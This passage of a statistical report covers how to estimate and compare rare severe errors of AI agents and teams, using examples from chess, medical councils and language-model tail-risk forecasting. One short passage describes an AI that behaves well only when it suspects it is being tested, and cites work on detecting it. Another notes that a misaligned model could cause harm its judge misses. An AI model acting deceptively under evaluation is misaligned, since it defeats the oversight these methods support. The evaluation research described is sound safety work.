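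These teams mostly divided the work or discussed it instead of voting on complete answers, and dividing a task adds chances for error. That may be why the threshold seems to conflict with the theory of voting, in which a vote removes a larger share of errors when they are rarer. The study also scores success and failure without grading severity, so its results provide little evidence about catastrophic errors.

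### Choosing the best answer and avoiding the worst

The importance of the final reviewer suggests asking how good a team's last step has to be. Maryanskyy (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, defines the quality of a *selector*, the rule or model that picks one of the members' answers, as

*s* = (quality of the selected answer − average quality) / (best quality − average quality),

where each term is an expected value. A random pick has *s* = 0 and a perfect one has *s* = 1. A mixed team then beats a strong single model if *s* exceeds

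*s*\* = (quality of the single model − team average) / (team's best − team average).

If a team's answers average 60 points, its best answer averages 80 and the single model scores 70, the team beats the single model only if the selector achieves more than half of the possible 20-point improvement over the team's average.

Maryanskyy tested this on 42 open-ended tasks, from coding to summaries. In each, judges compared the output of a team of three with an answer by Claude Opus alone. The table gives the share of comparisons the team won, counting ties as half a win. The judges in the first results column also picked the winning answers for some of the teams, so a separate panel that had picked none compared the outputs again.

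| Team | Last step | Original judges | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judges pick one answer | 81% | 61% |
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Haiku | Judges pick one answer | 93% | 73% |
| Three copies of Opus | Judges pick one answer | 51% | 50% |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Members vote | 50% | 51% |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | One model merges the answers | 18% | 31% |

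Picking one answer from a mixed team worked best, although the advantage shrank by more than half with independent judges. Maryanskyy concludes that copies of one model give a selector nothing to choose from. The independent judges declared a tie in all 756 comparisons between the copies' output and the single answer, which is hard to believe if the texts differed. The single answer was the best from a run with Opus alone, so the judges may have been comparing identical texts.

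The poor result for merging looks inconsistent with the medical councils, whose chairs also merged answers. One difference is that each council's chair was the highest-ranked model in its group, while the merged answers here were written by Claude Sonnet, a smaller model than Opus. A weaker model could easily spoil good answers when merging them, which would fit Wu and colleagues' finding about final reviewers. The team with Haiku, a small model, scored higher, but that comparison was unplanned and also removed GPT-5.4, so it is weak evidence for adding weak members.

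These comparisons record which answer judges prefer, and a preference for better writing is not evidence about disasters. Still, the definition of *s* helps explain the chess result. Suppose three candidate moves lose 0, 30 and 500 centipawns. A random pick loses 177 on average. A selector that recognises only the terrible move, and picks at random from the other two, loses 15 on average. Its *s* is (177 − 15)/177, or 0.92, even though it cannot identify the best move. If the moves lose 0, 30 and 60 instead, the same skill gives *s* = 0.5. Avoiding a disaster is easier than finding the best option, and it matters more when the worst candidate is very bad. The chess agents' grades for candidate moves suggest that they could recognise the terrible ones.

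### Where the chess pattern holds

| Study | Average quality | Severe errors | Team compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcolino and colleagues, Go | Games won | A few annotated positions | Best member, and copies of it |
| AlphaZero team, chess | Puzzles and Elo | Not counted | Ordinary AlphaZero |
| Misaghi and colleagues, eye disease | Diagnoses and completeness | Harm per model, severity only pooled | Average and best member |
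| Wu and colleagues, consultations | Weighted F1 | For single systems | Best single model |
| Kim, Gu and colleagues, agent tasks | Tasks completed | Not graded | One agent on the same model |
| Maryanskyy, open-ended tasks | Judges' preferences | Not counted | One answer by Opus |

These results most clearly match the first chess run in showing that teams can catch severe errors that a typical member makes. The Go team would have avoided two losing moves, and the medical councils gave severely harmful advice less than half as often as their average member.

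The medical councils seem to have given better advice in general, not just fewer disastrous answers. This departs from the pattern, in which typical decisions were no better than before. The flagship council's plans covered all the critical steps in 80% of cases, compared with 65% for its average member, and the other two councils improved by about 20 points. Wrong diagnoses also fell by roughly the same proportion as harmful answers.

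Part of the reason may be that their members differed in ability. A chair can improve on an average member by following the strongest one, and GPT-5.2 Pro alone produced complete plans in 90% of cases. The chess team was four copies of one model, so it had no stronger member to follow.

None of these studies compares a team's rate of severe errors with that of its best member, which is the comparison someone needs when deciding whether to replace a good model with a team. The eye study's data could be used for this comparison, because the judge graded the severity of every harmful answer. But the three councils made only six severe errors in total, so the result would be very imprecise.

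## Estimating the frequency of errors seen rarely or never

Severe errors are often so rare that an evaluation records few or none. The chess team's first run contained no blunders (moves that lose 400 centipawns or more). This makes a high blunder rate unlikely, but it doesn't show that the team never blunders.

Suppose every trial has the same probability *p* of an error, independently of the others. The chance of *n* trials without an error is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any rate at which a clean record would have less than a 5% chance. The highest rate they can't reject solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

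upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This is an upper *confidence bound* at the 95% level. If many testers use the formula, the bound will be too low for at most one in twenty of them.

When *p* is small, the bound is about 3/*n*. This follows from taking natural logarithms of both sides of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so *n*·*p* ≈ 3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this *rule of three* to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

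| Record without a blunder | Exact bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 314 moves | 0.95% of moves | 0.96% |
| 20 games | 13.9% of games | 15% |

The team could therefore blunder on almost 1% of its moves, or in about one game in seven, and still have a 5% chance of a record with no blunders.

This kind of bound covers only errors that someone would have noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a medical study with no recorded harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If a judge catches only half of the severe errors, the bound doubles from about 3/*n* to about 6/*n*. Missed errors matter a lot when a language model grades the answers, but hardly at all in chess, where an engine checks every move.

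### Moves or games

If moves were independent, the bounds of 1% per move and 14% per game would be equivalent, although the first sounds much more reassuring. The team's games averaged 15.7 moves, and a blunder rate of 0.95% per move implies a 13.9% chance of at least one blunder in a game of that length.

The bounds mean different things when blunders cluster. Le Mercier and colleagues didn't show the agents any earlier moves, so the agents could not carry confusion from one turn to the next through memory. But consecutive positions share most of their pieces and threats, so an agent that overlooks a threat on one turn may overlook it on the next.

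In an invented example, one game in ten reaches a kind of position that the team can't handle. The team blunders on 30% of its moves in those games and never in the others, so its overall rate is 3% of moves. The chance that twenty games would all avoid such positions is 12%, so a clean record would not be very surprising. Someone who treated the 314 moves as independent would put that chance at 0.97³¹⁴, or about 1 in 14,000, and would wrongly rule out a rate of 3%.

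The game is therefore the safer unit of analysis, because errors in different games have less in common. Even the bound for games is a little too low here, because six of the team's games averaged fewer than six moves and offered few chances to blunder. With only the 14 full-length games, the bound rises to 19%.

The choice of what to count also comes up elsewhere. If an AI agent attempts 100 tasks ten times each, the 1,000 runs provide a lot of information about those 100 tasks, but the sample for a claim about new tasks is only 100. In drug safety, *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends different probability calculations for counts of patients and for patient-years.

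### When a few errors do occur

The standard method for small counts is the *Clopper–Pearson interval*. Suppose a test finds *k* errors in *n* trials. The upper limit of the 95% interval is the rate at which *k* or fewer errors would have a probability of 2.5%. The lower limit is the rate at which *k* or more errors would have that probability. For rare errors, the limits depend almost entirely on *k*:

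| Errors observed | 95% interval for the expected number |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.69 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.57 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.22 |
| 3 | 0.62 to 8.77 |
| 5 | 1.62 to 11.67 |
| 10 | 4.80 to 18.39 |

Dividing by the number of trials gives the limits for the error rate. The upper limit for zero errors is 3.69 instead of 3 because the interval allows a 2.5% chance of missing the true value on each side, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% on one side. Software that computes Clopper–Pearson intervals therefore reports 16.8% for 20 clean games, not 13.9%.

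The lone chess agent made nine blunders in 400 moves. If the moves were independent, the interval for its true blunder rate would be 1.0% to 4.2%. The interval for the share of games with a blunder depends on how the blunders were spread across the 20 games. It is 3% to 38% if they all fell in three games, and 23% to 68% if each fell in a different game. The medical councils gave six severely harmful answers out of 300, for an interval of 0.7% to 4.3%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the three councils answered the same 100 cases.

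The formula taught in most introductory courses, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable for such small counts. The chess team chose the worst-ranked candidate once in 314 moves. The simple formula gives an interval from −0.3% to 0.9%, while the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.01% to 1.8%. With no errors, the simple interval contains only zero. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) warns doctors that the common approximations don't work in that case.

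A Bayesian analysis can also use what people knew before the test. It starts from a *prior*, a distribution describing how plausible each error rate is, and updates it with the results. Without prior knowledge, analysts often choose one of several priors that are meant to be neutral. After 20 games without an error, a uniform prior gives an average estimate of errors in 4.5% of games, while the Jeffreys prior, also a common choice, gives 2.4%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should instead use the knowledge they have, because supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting advice.

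The same paper warns that using cautious upper bounds can lead to worse decisions later. Suppose a new treatment has caused no deaths in 20 patients, while an old one is known to kill 3%. A hospital that uses the 14% bound as the new treatment's death rate will always prefer the old one, even if the new one is probably safer. The bound is high mainly because few patients have received the new treatment.

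### Proving a rate of one in a million

Solving the formula for *n* gives the number of trials needed to support a target rate at 95% confidence:

| Target rate | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | About 4.74 million |

The chess team took 137 seconds per move, so three million moves would take a single team 13 years. Many copies could play at the same time, but they would all have to be the same version, because trials run before a developer changes the model are, strictly speaking, evidence about a different system.

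Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) made the classic argument that testing alone can't establish the failure rates required of the most critical software. The immediate trigger, according to their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), was a requirement of less than one failure per billion hours for some safety-critical systems. By the rule of three, supporting this rate would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years.

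The Bayesian version of their argument is just as discouraging. Let failures occur at a constant but unknown rate λ, with every rate equally plausible beforehand. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another *t* hours is

∫ *t*₀·e^(−λ*t*₀) · e^(−λ*t*) dλ = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*),

where the integral runs over all λ from zero upwards. With *t* = *t*₀ this is one half. A tester who has seen a system run for a year without failing can thus give only even odds that it will run for another year. To have even odds of surviving a billion hours, the tester must either watch a billion hours of faultless operation or have strong evidence from somewhere else, such as a proof that the program is correct.

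Current tests of AI agents have much more modest aims. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for approving an agent together with the people who review part of its work. In their case study, 16 systems audited 750 medical records, for example to determine whether a patient's kidneys were injured after a CT scan. The target accuracy was 76%. Even 750 perfect audits would only have shown that the error rate was below 0.4%.

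### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Counting failures treats every clean trial alike, although some may have come much closer to failure than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues use this difference to forecast failures that have not happened yet. They define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that a single sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. If a tester tries two queries once each, one with a probability of one in 10,000 and the other one in a billion, both will look safe, but the first is far more dangerous.

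Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. *Extreme value theory*, the statistics of maxima, implies that for many distributions the highest values follow a simple pattern. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and assume that in the tail the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly with that score. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. −log *Q*(*n*) therefore shrinks by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold.

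For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1% have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% of at least one in 10,000. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third, so the forecast keeps shrinking it by a third:

| Queries, *n* | Exponent | *Q*(*n*) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
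| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 464 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A tester who tried each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no failure.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances, put to Claude models from 2024. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries, not just the riskiest.

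Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate directly, rather than the probability of a harmful answer of any kind. In a smaller experiment that sampled answers, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest query would have a more than 50% chance of eliciting a harmful answer.

The main assumption is that the ten highest scores already lie on the line that describes the extreme tail. If one query in 50,000 belongs to a different and much more dangerous type, a test of 1,000 queries will probably contain none, and the fitted line will not reflect them. Forecasts are also riskier when they cover many more queries than the test did. Jones and colleagues checked theirs only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, while deployed models receive billions of queries.

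### Sampling from an unsafe copy

In a follow-up, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) consider the full range of harmful answers instead of one fixed sentence. They first show how much testing each request only once can miss, using 313 harmful requests and five models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely next word, but 74% at least once in 10,000 random samples per request. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

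Drawing 10,000 samples per query is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They create an unsafe copy of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that makes it less likely to refuse. They sample answers from the copy and correct for the fact that it misbehaves more often:

estimated risk = average of (probability under the original / probability under the copy) × *h*,

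where *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model gives harmful answers once in 10,000 tries and the copy once in ten, with every harmful answer equally inflated. Among 500 samples from the copy, about 50 are harmful. Each has a weight of 1/1,000, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would usually have found no harmful answer in 500 tries. In the experiments, importance sampling matched ordinary estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

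The method fails when the copy rarely produces one kind of harm, which *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls *under-coverage*. Suppose the original model can cause harm in two ways, each with a probability of one in 20,000. The copy causes the first kind 10% of the time but the second only once in a million tries. Nearly every set of 500 samples will miss the second kind and give an estimate of half the true risk. If a set does include it, that single answer has a weight of 50 and raises the estimate to about 10%, a thousand times too high. The estimate is still correct on average over all possible sets, but an evaluator with only one set can't rely on that average.

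Testers also need access to the model's internal activations and a judge that recognises harmful answers. Angell and colleagues point out that a sufficiently capable misaligned system might cause harm in ways the judge doesn't detect.

### Estimating without a failing input

Some failures may be so rare or well hidden that no search finds an example. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating their probability from the structure of the network. One motivation is to detect a deceptive AI system that behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Such a system would occasionally mistake a test for real use, so its probability of failing a test would be tiny but higher than an honest system's. Accurate estimates of very small probabilities could distinguish the deceptive system from the honest one.

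The basic procedure follows a distribution through the network:

1. The tester describes the inputs by a probability distribution instead of a list of examples.
2. The tester approximates the distribution of activations after the first layer, for instance by a normal distribution with matching means and covariances.
3. The tester repeats this for each layer, including those of a *catastrophe detector*, a second network that flags harmful outputs.
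4. The last distribution gives the probability that the detector raises a flag.

The estimated probability of a catastrophe can be positive even if nobody knows an input that causes one, but it can be far too low if it wrongly assumes that features are independent. Suppose the detector flags an output only when 20 features are active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. Assuming independence, the estimate is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. But if one unusual kind of input activates all 20 features and makes up a millionth of all inputs, the true probability is at least 10⁻⁶. Assuming that the members of an ensemble fail independently is the same mistake.

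The Alignment Research Center reported that its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling in experiments, and that it didn't know how to build a suitable catastrophe detector.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, made the problem measurable by estimating how often a small language model will choose a particular word fragment as its next output when given random inputs. One of their methods splits the activations from each input into a part that favours the target fragment and a remainder, then combines every such part with every remainder. A thousand inputs yield a million artificial combinations, some of which may produce the target even if no real input in the sample did. The method assumes that the two parts are independent.

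*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs, using outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Methods that searched for inputs producing the rare output often found none and estimated its probability as zero. Wu and Hilton's recombination method avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest outputs.

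Parulekar and Liu's own method, a form of *multilevel splitting*, breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, nine steps with a probability of one in ten each multiply to one in a billion. The method starts with a population of activations and keeps those that come closest to producing the target. It then copies these with slight variations and repeats the selection with a stricter threshold. The estimates were less biased than those of the recombination method but more scattered, and some were far too low. Parulekar and Liu trace the worst underestimates to the curve they fitted to the activations, because its tails didn't match those of the real distribution.

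Which method is better therefore depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, the recombination method did better because it usually erred on the high side. Safety auditors might reasonably prefer a method that errs in that direction.

These results come from models with one to four layers, and the event was the output of a single word fragment rather than a harmful plan of action. The reference values were also uncertain because they came from 4.3 billion random inputs, in which an output with a probability of one in a billion appears about four times. If it is observed four times, the 95% confidence interval for the expected count is 1.1 to 10.2.

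### Spending the test budget where the tail arises

Evaluators can also get a more precise estimate from a fixed number of trials by oversampling the situations where errors are most likely. Suppose 5% of chess positions are sharp, with a blunder rate of 10%, and the rest are quiet, with a rate of 0.1%. The overall rate is about 0.6%. An estimate from 1,000 random positions has a standard error of 0.24 percentage points. With 500 sharp and 500 quiet positions, weighted by how common each type is, the standard error is 0.15 points. Random sampling would need about 2,600 positions to be as precise. This works only if the evaluator can recognise sharp positions and knows how common they are.

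*Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault et al.) extends this idea to processes with several steps. Its method estimates CVaR, the mean result over the worst share of runs. It applies when an evaluator can start the process at any step, as one can set up a chess position without playing the game that led to it. The method first samples every step equally in a short pilot test, then uses the results to calculate an influence σ for each step, which measures how much the randomness at that step affects the CVaR estimate. A step that gets *n* samples adds about σ²/*n* to the expected squared error, and the total error is smallest when each step's share of the samples is proportional to its σ.

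For instance, suppose two steps have influences of 3 and 1, and the budget is 400 samples. An equal split gives an error of 9/200 + 1/200 = 0.05. A split of 300 to 100 gives 9/300 + 1/100 = 0.04. The gain is larger when many steps have little influence.

On CliffWalking, a simulated walk along the edge of a cliff, the method's squared error was 41% lower than that of a plan that sampled each step according to how often runs reach it, and 76% lower than that of complete runs, with the same budget. When language models reviewed financial questions in six calls, complete runs had 2.4 to 3.4 times the squared error of a more cautious version of the method.

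The pilot is the weak point. If a step leads to disaster 1% of the time, a pilot with 20 samples will miss the disaster 82% of the time. The software may then classify the step as harmless and give it few further samples. The cautious version reduces this danger by averaging the sampling plan with one that allocates samples according to how often runs reach each step, but both plans can still give a rarely visited step too few samples to reveal a disaster there.

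Restarting a process at a given step is also harder with an AI agent that has spent hours changing files and sending messages than with a chess player, because the evaluator would have to restore everything that could affect the agent's next action.

### When use differs from the test

All these methods estimate how often errors occur under particular conditions, and the estimates for very rare errors are the most sensitive to a change in those conditions. If the exceedance rates in testing and in use differ by at most ε at any threshold, an error rate can be up to ε higher in use than in testing. For example, if the rate in testing is one in a million, but one case per thousand in use differs from the test, the rate in use could be 1,001 in a million. Three million error-free trials can't rule this out, because the extra errors come from cases that the test didn't include.

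Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, derive the corresponding limit for CVaR. If *b* is the largest possible loss and ε is smaller than α, then

CVaR(α) in use ≤ (ε/α)·*b* + (1 − ε/α)·CVaR(α − ε) in testing.

Suppose a move can lose at most 1,000 centipawns, and the worst 8% of tested moves lost 150 on average. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, the worst tenth of moves in use could lose up to 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 150 = 320 centipawns on average. Once ε reaches α, the upper bound on this average is the maximum loss of 1,000 centipawns.

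In practice, nobody knows ε, and small changes in wording can greatly change the risk. Angell and colleagues had another model reword the harmful requests without trying to trick the models being tested. For one question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated risk of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. They also forecast the risk of unseen queries quite accurately, but they had randomly split a collection of such rewordings into test and deployment sets. Both sets presumably contained versions of the same questions, which makes forecasting easier than it would be for new questions.

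The chess team's clean record covers only games with honest teammates, one opponent and one set of openings. When Le Mercier and colleagues replaced one agent with an imposter that used highly optimised strategies, the median final score fell from +198 to −284.5. Unanimity also became a less reliable sign of a good move, as unanimous moves lost 80 centipawns on average in games with an imposter, compared with 19 in the honest team's games.

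Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release and updating the forecast as new queries arrive. This could reveal a gradual change in how people use a model before the change causes a failure. It is less useful against an attacker who finds a new kind of query, because the failure may be the first sign of the change.

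## Testing a difference between two systems with few runs

Two equally good systems rarely get the same score in a test. The lone chess agent made nine blunders (moves that lose at least 400 centipawns) in 400 moves, and the team made none in the 314 moves of its first run. Statisticians judge whether luck could explain such a difference by calculating how often luck alone would produce one at least as large.

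### P-values and power

Suppose the lone agent and the team are equally prone to blunders, so that the nine blunders fell at random among all 714 moves. The chance that they all fell among the lone agent's 400 is

(400/714) × (399/713) × … × (392/706) = 0.0052.

The chance that they all fell among the team's 314 moves, which would be even more surprising, is 0.0006. Together, these probabilities add up to 0.0058, or about 0.006. This is the *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real difference. The assumption of no difference is the *null hypothesis*, and this calculation is *Fisher's exact test*. By convention, researchers call a difference *statistically significant* if its p-value is below 0.05.

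The probability that the two players are equally prone to blunders depends partly on how plausible that was before the games, so a p-value of 0.006 doesn't mean the probability is 0.6%. The test also assumes that moves are independent, which is doubtful.

The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Suppose the lone agent's true blunder rate is 30% of games and the team never blunders. With 20 games each, Fisher's test gives a p-value below 0.05 only if the lone agent blunders in at least five games, which happens 76% of the time. If the team instead blunders in 15% of games, the test detects the improvement less than a quarter of the time. Detecting it with 80% power, the usual target, would take about 118 games per player. A non-significant result from 20 games each is therefore weak evidence that two players are equally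 safe.

A test that can produce a very small p-value may still have low power. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, confused power with the smallest possible p-value in a draft and then corrected the mistake. With eight test cases, the smallest possible p-value was 2/256, or about 0.008. For the test to have 80% power, however, the better system has to win each case with a probability of about 80%, even if it never loses one.

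Researchers should calculate statistical power before the experiment. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against calculating it afterwards from the observed difference, because the calculation then only restates the result, always giving low power for a small difference and high power for a large one.

### What the usual tests compare

| Test | What it compares | How a few huge losses affect it |
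|---|---|---|
| t-test | Means | They raise the difference, but also the estimated noise |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | Ranked differences within pairs | Each counts only as a high rank |
| Mann–Whitney | Ranks of all observations | Very little if they are rare |
| Fisher's exact | Counts above a threshold | Each counts once, whatever its size |
| Permutation | Any statistic | Depends on the statistic |
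| Bootstrap | Any statistic, usually as an interval | Depends on the statistic, and unreliable with few of them |

The *t-test* divides the difference between two means by its standard error, and a ratio beyond about 2 is significant in large samples. Suppose one of two systems has *k* disasters of equal size *L* in *n* decisions, the other has none, and all other losses are negligible. The difference in means is *kL*/*n* and its standard error is about *L*√*k*/*n*, so the ratio is about √*k*, regardless of the size of the disasters. A single disaster gives a ratio of about 1, and at least four are needed for significance. Welch's t-test suits this situation better because it allows the two systems to have different variances, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports an experiment in which it still gave too many false alarms in small samples.

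The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* works on pairs, such as two games from the same opening. It ranks the differences by size, ignoring their sign, and compares the total rank of the positive differences with that of the negative ones. This makes it robust to outliers, which is a drawback if the outliers are the disasters. Suppose a new system does better than the old one by 25 to 75 centipawns in each of 11 games, 50 on average, and worse by 900 in the twelfth. The negative difference gets rank 12 and the ranks of the positive ones add up to 66, so the result favours the new system with p = 0.03, even though its mean result is 29 centipawns worse.

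The *Mann–Whitney test* does not require paired observations. It ranks the observations from both systems together and checks whether one system's tend to rank higher. This is equivalent to measuring how often a random loss from one system exceeds a random loss from the other.

A *permutation test* repeatedly shuffles the system labels on the results, recalculates the difference between the systems each time, and counts how often it is at least as large as the observed difference. The test works with any statistic, including CVaR (the mean loss over the worst share of cases). But a statistic that focuses on the tail cannot compensate for having too few catastrophic errors in the data. If there are only nine blunders and one player made them all, their exact sizes hardly matter, because the p-value mostly depends on how often shuffling assigns all nine to the same player.

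The *bootstrap* draws a new sample of the same size from the observed results, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the statistic. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the values form an interval. The bootstrap can't produce an event that is missing from the data. The chess team's first 20 games contained no blunders, so no resample contains one, and the interval for the blunder rate runs from zero to zero.

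### Nine against none

The p-value of 0.006 treats every move as a separate observation. If games are the unit, the comparison depends on how many of the lone agent's 20 games contained at least one of its nine blunders. The team had no games with blunders in its first run.

| Lone agent's games with a blunder | Fisher's test | Paired test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.063 |
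| 6 | 0.020 | 0.031 |
| 9 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

The evidence is stronger than the count of moves suggests if the nine blunders came in nine different games, but it falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance if they all came in four. Six of the team's games were also very short, with few chances to blunder, so even these p-values are somewhat too favourable to the team.

The last column uses the fact that both players started from the same 20 openings. *McNemar's test* ignores openings on which both players blundered or neither did. If *m* openings remain and all favour the same player, the p-value is 2·(1/2)ᵐ, the chance of *m* heads or *m* tails in *m* coin tosses. This is below 0.05 only when *m* is at least six.

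Le Mercier and colleagues report two other tests of the lone agent against the team. One, a paired Wilcoxon test on the final scores, gives p = 0.033. This is moderate evidence that the team usually reached better positions by the end, but the test does not directly measure blunders.

Le Mercier and colleagues' other test combines three figures from each game: the final score, the share of best moves, and the share of moves that lost more than 200 centipawns. *Hotelling's T²* measures the distance between the two players' average profiles, accounting for how much each figure varies and how the figures are correlated. They shuffled the games' labels 20,000 times and found p = 0.009. Shuffling whole games is a good choice because it preserves the dependence between moves in the same game.

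However, the joint test measures distance in any direction, so the team's *lower* share of best moves adds to the distance just as its better final scores do. That lower share comes largely from the six short games. The p-value is therefore good evidence that the two sets of games differ, but it does not show that the team has a thinner tail.

### A mean that rose while the ranks stayed the same

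In the team's second run, the agents also received a report on their teammates' trustworthiness before voting. The mean loss was 17.2 centipawns per move higher than in the first run (95% interval 4.9 to 30.5, from a bootstrap that resampled whole games). But a Mann–Whitney test on the individual moves gave p = 0.87, which is almost no evidence of a difference.

Both results can be right, because 71% of the increase came from the worst-ranked moves, of which there were nine in the second run and one in the first. Such moves have little effect on ranks. Suppose two players each make 400 moves with the same spread of losses, and then nine of one player's middling moves, which lost about 30 centipawns each, become blunders that lose 540. This raises that player's mean loss by 9 × 510/400, or 11.5 centipawns. But when moves are ranked by loss, a middling move is already above half of the other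 player's moves, so turning it into a blunder can only lift it above the other half. The chance that a random move by this player loses more than a random move by the other rises from 50% to 51.1%. The Mann–Whitney test gives p = 0.58, and would give the same p-value if the blunders were ten times as large.

The Mann–Whitney result supports the view that the team's typical move was no worse in the second run, but it is no evidence that the tail was unchanged. Someone who reported only that test would have missed most of the difference between the runs.

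The evidence for a worse tail is not very strong either. Nine of 398 moves in one group were worst-ranked, against one of 314 in the other. Fisher's test gives p = 0.049 for this difference, even if every move is treated as independent. A significant difference also wouldn't show that the report caused it, since the report came too late to explain most of the worst-ranked moves.

Across the two runs combined, the teams chose the worst-ranked candidate about as often as the lone agent did, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of 1.

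### How many trials a comparison needs

Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the true error rates of two systems. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of independent trials needed *per system* is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.014875/0.000025, or about 4,700 runs per system.

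| Error rates | Trials per system |
|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 432 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 47,000 |

To detect a halving of a rare error, the evaluator needs to test each system on about 47 divided by the higher error rate trials. The experiment will then record about 47 errors by the worse system and half as many by the better one, however rare the errors are. The chess experiment recorded only nine blunders. If the higher rate were 1%, each system would have to play about 4,700 moves, which would take the team more than a week of continuous play at 137 seconds per move.

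Differences in average scores can take far fewer runs to detect than differences in the rates of rare errors. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that nine runs of a whole benchmark per agent are enough to detect an improvement of 2 percentage points with 80% power, and 15 runs with 95% power. The calculation assumes that scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs, and it covers only the noise between runs on a fixed set of tasks.

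An experiment with plenty of power to detect a difference in average quality can therefore have almost no power to detect a difference in severe errors. If average quality improved significantly but severe errors did not change significantly, the second result may only mean that hardly any severe errors occurred.

### Pairing on the same openings or questions

If two systems answer the same questions, some of the noise cancels out. A hard question lowers both scores, so the *difference* between the scores varies less than it would with separate sets of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a free reduction in variance and recommends paired comparisons wherever possible. If *r* is the correlation between the two systems' scores across questions,

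standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2·*r*·SE_A·SE_B).

With equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance, so half as many questions give the same precision.

For rare errors, how much pairing helps depends on whether the two systems fail on the same cases. With error rates of 1% and 0.5%, as before, pairing hardly helps if the systems fail independently. But if the better system fails only where the worse one also fails, every disagreement favors the better system, and about 1,600 shared cases are enough instead of 4,700 per system.

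The choice of test for paired data also matters more when errors are rare. In simulations in *On the Validity of Fisher Randomization Tests under the Weak Null* (2026), a permutation test that compared units within pairs was much more powerful for rare outcomes than another method with the same protection against false alarms.

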